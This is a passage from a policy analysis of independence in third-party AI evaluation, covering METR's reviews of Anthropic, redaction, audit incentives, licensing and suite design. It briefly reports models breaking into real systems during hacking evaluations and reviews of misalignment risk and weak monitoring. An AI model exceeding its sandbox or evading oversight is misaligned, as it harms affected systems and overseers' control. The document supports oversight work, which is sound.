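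A developer that controls publication can limit what readers learn from even a frank evaluator. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check how METR interpreted it.

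None of these ties proves that an evaluator has been lenient. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These verdicts are evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes, but they can't show whether an evaluator with fewer ties would have been harsher.

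Counting ties would also be unfair to candid organisations. Much of what critics know about METR comes from METR, and an evaluator that disclosed nothing would appear to have no ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks independence can't be measured in absolute terms and cites a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. A regulator can make that judgement only if the details are on record.

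### Separate bodies with the same test

Evaluators often have one of the two kinds of independence without the other. Frontier Model Forum (2025) suggests that outside assessments can "add robust methodological independence". They do so only if the assessors use their own methods. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR offered to help governments and other auditors run evaluation procedures that METR had designed. Such an auditor could be completely independent of METR and the developer and still repeat any mistake in the procedure. The European AI Office could likewise repeat any mistake in SecureBio's virology test by reusing it.

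A company's team can use independent methods without being independent of the company. For example, OpenAI's in-house version of ExploitBench used newly disclosed flaws, but OpenAI decided what to publish about it.

| | Same test as the developer's main one | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| **Team inside the company** | Can catch slips in running the test | Can catch flaws in the main test, but the company controls the results |
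| **Outside body** | Can catch misreported results, but not flaws in the test | Can catch both |

### A short reporting form

The form below combines these measures in a new way and is not an existing standard. Two evaluators would fill it in together whenever someone wants to treat their results as separate evidence. The example entries continue the invented cases above.

| Item | Example entry | Main weakness |
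|---|---|---|
| Shared parts | 2 of 7 shared, 3 different, 2 unknown (29% to 57%) | Treats all parts as equally important |
| Results on models with a confirmed ability | 40 models; A missed 8, B missed 8, both missed 6 | The next model may be harder to assess |
| Excess agreement | 0.69 allowing for accuracy, 0.58 allowing for difficulty too | Depends on the baseline and the sample |
| Flaws found | A found 20, B found 15, 10 in common; at least 30 in total | Misses flaws that neither method can detect |
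| Money and free services | B receives free model access from the developer and 10% of its income from the regulator | Does not cover personal ties |
| Staff, past four years | One of B's testers left the developer 14 months ago; no current job talks | Depends on honest disclosure |
| Selection | The regulator chose A; the developer chose B | Does not show whether B hopes for more work |
| Publication | The developer removed evidence central to one of B's findings | Readers cannot judge what is missing |

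The form has no total score because an evaluator with no financial ties to a developer might still have copied that developer's test, and a total could hide this. Evaluators could complete the rows on parts and ties now, since those need only good records. The rows on errors need a shared set of models with confirmed abilities. A government is probably in the best position to assemble that set, because developers may be more willing to lend models to it than to one another.

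## How to keep evaluators independent

A regulator can learn from a disclosure form that a developer chose and paid its evaluator, but disclosure doesn't change that arrangement. Governments can go further by deciding who pays evaluators, who assigns them, what they may see and publish, and which tests count. Most of these measures protect evaluators from the companies they test, but few keep evaluators' methods diverse, and the measure with the best evidence could make those methods more alike.

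### Random assignment and central pay

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The system had safeguards that looked strict: the regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

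They did not work. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements. When independent engineering colleges repeated the measurements, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings had falsely put the plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit.

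The experiment covered 473 plants, and about half of them kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. They had the engineering colleges recheck a random 20% of readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

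False passes fell by 80%, to an implied rate of about 6%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement seems to have come from the incentives and not from better auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could still pay its auditor on the side. Without random assignment, an auditor who wanted repeat business would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. A government that copied only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same results. The auditors' fee alone was nearly double the usual price, not counting the rechecks.

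Random rechecks would also deter less in AI testing, where evaluators do a few large evaluations instead of many small ones. If a regulator randomly rechecks 20% of reports, an auditor who files ten false ones has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. An evaluator who files only one false report has a 20% chance, so an AI regulator would have to recheck a much larger share of reports.

A more important difference is that nobody in Gujarat disputed how to measure pollution. The colleges used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, so the rechecks could expose dishonest reports but not a flawed method. Suppose an AI regulator copied the scheme exactly and paid evaluators according to how well their results matched a recheck with the official suite. An evaluator whose unusual test found a danger that the suite missed would be paid less, which would encourage a monoculture.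 The regulator could avoid this by measuring evaluators' accuracy on AI models whose abilities are already confirmed, or by paying for the discovery of any dangerous ability that reviewers can reproduce, whatever method the evaluator used.

### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar separation between AI companies and their auditors. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to AI companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, which is also meant to give new auditing firms steady funding. The paper argues for using private auditors partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the ability of independent federal agencies to do neutral technical work themselves.

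AISI and CAISI also test models, so the proposal overstates the problem by describing AI safety claims as resting entirely on tests by companies and the vendors they choose. But it is right that companies choose their private evaluators. OpenAI, for example, chose all four of the outside assessors it announced in November.

The plan includes the first two Gujarat changes, but its four main recommendations don't mention rechecks or paying evaluators for accuracy. It is also voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. Making it compulsory wouldn't guarantee participation. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, but about 30% of the plants in the experiment still submitted none in a given year, though some of them may not have been covered by the rule.

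Neutral assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat's experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. In AI, SecureBio made or ran eight of the 20 biology tests named in recent safety documents, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio as one of the company's outside evaluators. A random draw from such a small field would often pick an evaluator whose test the developer had already used.

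A clearinghouse could instead choose an evaluator at random from those whose tests share the fewest parts with the developer's own. This would protect both institutional and methodological independence, and it would require little more than good records of where each test's parts came from. However, the evaluator whose method differs most may not be the most expert.

### Separating the author of a test from the judge

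In its October criticism of Executive Order 14409, the Federation of American Scientists argues that having the NSA both write and judge the classified benchmark leaves no outside party with the technical expertise to catch errors. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

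The centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, so the Federation considers the extra time and expense manageable. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

However, avoiding developers' money does not solve the problem with the NSA's double role, because the proposed assessors depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. A centre that found the benchmark badly flawed would have to criticise part of its main customer. An Energy Department laboratory might be a better choice, because it also has staff with security clearances but gets most of its money from outside the Department of Defense.

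The assessor's task matters as much as its budget. It should run its own small test instead of rerunning the NSA's benchmark. It should test mainly models that the NSA has placed below the threshold, because nobody else will look at those models again. The order's 30 days of government access apply only to models above the threshold, so the assessor would need a separate agreement with developers to test models below it.

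The SAFE AI Act would combine the same roles and also let the government block a release. An error in the NSA's benchmark can lead the government to skip a closer look at a model that needs one. Under the draft bill, an error could also keep a harmless model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval.

### What evaluators may see and publish

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, January 2026) divides access into three aspects: the model itself, information about it, and time. It also defines three levels of access. At the lowest level, "black-box" evaluators can send prompts to the model and read its answers, and get minimal information about it. "Grey-box" evaluators get somewhat deeper access to the model and substantial information. "White-box" evaluators can examine the model's internal workings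 and get comprehensive information.

Deeper access mainly reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability, for example because evaluators can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It also creates a security risk and takes staff time from both the evaluator and the developer.

But access is only useful if evaluators can turn it into evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the access AI companies have promised produces useful results. Three pieces of work METR published about Anthropic in autumn 2026 illustrate the difficulty.

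| Published | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic's own test scores and answers, plus a few METR tests | Could review and edit the summary | Not stated; METR approved the final text |
| 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
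| 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In September, before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR did a preliminary check of how well the model could do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests. METR reached the conclusion, but most of the new evidence came from Anthropic, so any error in Anthropic's benchmarks would have affected both organisations' views. METR was not paid for the work, but that did not make its evidence any less dependent on Anthropic.

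The October review was narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers read only the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

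Even this little access is useful. Reviewers who can read only a report can check whether its conclusion follows from its evidence. They can also discover that a correct conclusion rests on the wrong reason, which matters here because limited ability becomes a weaker reason for reassurance with each more capable model. And they can compare the internal report with the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

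Evaluators who see only a company's report cannot establish that it is accurate or complete, because the company may have missed something in its own records. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of hacking evaluations for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records, which the company noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. A reviewer with only the July findings could not have known about it. Anthropic found it partly because outsiders were going to read the raw records.

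Anthropic has since changed its terms. On 15 October, it announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard for an embedded team to achieve fully, because its work requires the company's continued cooperation.

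The November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research came with far more data and far more redaction. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The safety concern is reasonable, and the cuts also benefit Anthropic commercially. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

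The veto in October went unused, but the milder right to redact in November was used to remove a great deal, probably because deeper access exposes evaluators to more secrets. Regulators should therefore look at what readers received as well as at the contract.

Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Because it was removed, readers can't interpret it themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it must rely on opaque judgement. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors. A second evaluator could reduce this conflict by examining the same confidential material and publishing its own conclusions. If the two evaluators disagreed,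 the public would at least know that the evidence was ambiguous.

### When one evaluation covers several models

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign the safety chapter to get outside evaluations. The evaluators must be independent, suitably expert, and able to protect sensitive information. A company is exempt if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It is also exempt for any risk on which its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

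The second exemption saves money and scarce expertise, but it lets one mistake spread. Suppose five related models all have the same dangerous ability, and an evaluation misses it 10% of the time. If evaluators test only the first and the other four rely on that result, there is a 10% chance that all five escape detection. If evaluators test each model separately and their misses are independent, the chance is 1 in 100,000. The average number of missed models is the same in both cases, half a model out of five. But with separate tests, somebody will almost certainly find the ability in at least one model, which is a good reason to re-examine the others. (The real difference would be smaller, because evaluators who use similar tests on related models tend to make the same mistakes.)

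The Code limits the damage this exemption can do. A reference model released since the Code's publication must have gone through the full risk assessment, so a company can't build a long chain in which each exempt model serves as the reference for the next. If a reference model loses its status as safe, the company has six months to find another or meet the duties it skipped. Because the new model can't noticeably outscore the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, the exemption will mostly help smaller or cheaper versions of existing models.

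These safeguards mainly work after somebody has found the error, and the exemption reduces the number of people looking for it. The AI Office could follow Gujarat's example by sending outside evaluators to a random fifth of exempt models. The evaluators should use different tests from the ones that justified the exemption.

### Licensing evaluators

California has moved towards official recognition of evaluators. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story, describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. Senate Bill 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies and whether to define an adequate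 AI audit.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator, told CalMatters that evaluators worry about losing access and contracts. She paraphrased their concern as "We want them to let us back in." A licence doesn't remove that worry, because a licensed evaluator still needs the next contract. Every auditor in Gujarat was certified, and each audit team had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. These qualifications didn't prevent false reports, which resulted from the auditors' incentives.

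Licensing can do more to screen out incompetent evaluators. A regulator could give each applicant ten AI models known to have a dangerous ability and require the applicant to detect it in at least eight. An evaluator that detects the ability 90% of the time would pass the exam 93% of the time, while one that detects it only half the time would pass 5% of the time.

The same exam would often exclude evaluators whose methods are mediocre but different. An evaluator with a 70% detection rate would fail about 62% of the time, even if it specialised in cases that all the others missed. Test C in the earlier example would also have failed, although it detected the two dangerous models that the stronger tests missed.

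Licensing therefore probably both raises the minimum quality and narrows entry. The balance depends on what the licence requires. Rules about security, conflicts of interest and complete reporting would exclude some small groups that can't afford to comply, but evaluators could still choose their own methods. Requiring approval of methods would be more restrictive, and premature for some risks. Cotra points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A regulator that licensed particular methods now would standardize practice before anyone knew which methods worked.

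*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) instead proposes grading audits on four assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. If each audit were labeled with its level, readers could distinguish a brief check from a deep investigation without the government having to forbid brief checks. But an auditor could have a high level of access and still use the same tests as everyone else, so the label should also name the methods used.

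A regulator could also require a licence only for evaluators who support a claim that a model is safe. Anyone could submit evidence of a dangerous ability, and the regulator would have to review it if others could reproduce it. That would protect the public from careless approvals without excluding capable outsiders. The main drawback would be the time reviewers spend on weak or malicious submissions.

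### Rules that keep an official suite from crowding out other tests

A government that adopts an official suite can write rules into it that leave room for other methods. The table lists five such rules and their closest equivalents among the regimes covered here.

| Rule | What it protects against | Main cost | Adopted by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Tests that models have outgrown or learned | A gap if no replacement is ready | No |
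| Rotating secret questions | Training towards the test | Fewer people can find mistakes | Partly: Chinese assessors draw a sample of questions, but the provider knows the whole bank; the American benchmark is secret, and outsiders can't tell whether its tasks change |
| A reserved share for other methods | Dangers that the suite leaves out | Results that are harder to compare | Partly: the EU Code requires open-ended testing but reserves no share of time or money |
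| Two suppliers per risk | One supplier's mistakes | A second contract | No: one consortium won the EU contract that covers biological threats |
| Justified alternatives | The loss of sound but unfamiliar tests | Expert staff to judge them | Yes: a company can prove compliance with the EU's AI Act without following the Code |

Expiry dates suit AI particularly well because its tests go out of date quickly. If an understaffed regulator lets a test expire before it has a new one, developers should have to keep running the old test and reporting the results, but a pass should no longer count as proof of compliance. Companies that wanted the legal certainty back would then have a reason to help build a replacement.

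The government could replace the oldest third of the questions each year. No question would stay in use for more than three years, and each version would share two thirds of its questions with the last to keep scores comparable. The right pace depends on how quickly questions leak and models improve, and three years may be too long for a hacking test.

A regulator should measure the reserved share in evaluators' time rather than the number of tests, because a company could meet a target of three extra tests with three trivial ones. The regulator could, for example, require a fifth of all evaluation time to go to methods that share no tasks, grader or threat scenario with the suite. There is no direct evidence for that figure or any other. The case for the rule rests on the earlier arithmetic about adding a mediocre but independent test to the official one.

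The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed illustrate the case for a second supplier. All of them happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. A second supplier would not have prevented this, but it would have given Anthropic results from hacking evaluations that the fault didn't affect. The second contract can be much smaller than the first, as long as the two suppliers don't hire the same subcontractors or use the same grader.

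Accepting alternative tests helps only if companies believe the regulator will judge those tests fairly. A company that has to guess how the regulator will respond will choose the official test, much as sound banks in Rhee and Dogra's model avoid projects that the regulator can't recognise. The AI Office could publish its reasons each time it accepts or rejects an unusual method, so that the next company has a precedent. It would also have to stop companies from using this freedom to find an easier test. For example, it could require a company that wants to replace the official test to run both tests once on the same model and publish both results.
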